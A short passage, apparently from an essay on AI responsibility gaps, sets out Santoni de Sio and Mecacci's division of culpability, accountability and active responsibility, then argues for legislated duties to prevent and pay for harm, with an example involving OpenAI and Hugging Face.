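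A rule about who pays also doesn't settle who is to blame. In 2021 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided Matthias's problem into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Culpability is about blame, and the two kinds of accountability are about whether people can explain their part in what happened, to those affected or to the public. Active responsibility is the duty to prevent future harm, and Lemieux and Abouzeid consider this the only gap that design can close.

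Legislators can decide in advance who must prevent harm and who must pay for it, even if nobody turns out to deserve blame. They shouldn't insist that someone is always to blame, because sometimes a careful developer has simply been unlucky. Public accountability needs separate rules. For example, if OpenAI gave Hugging Face the computing resources that Delangue asked for, Hugging Face would be compensated, but OpenAI would not have to explain to anyone else why it restarted its tests on 7 July.
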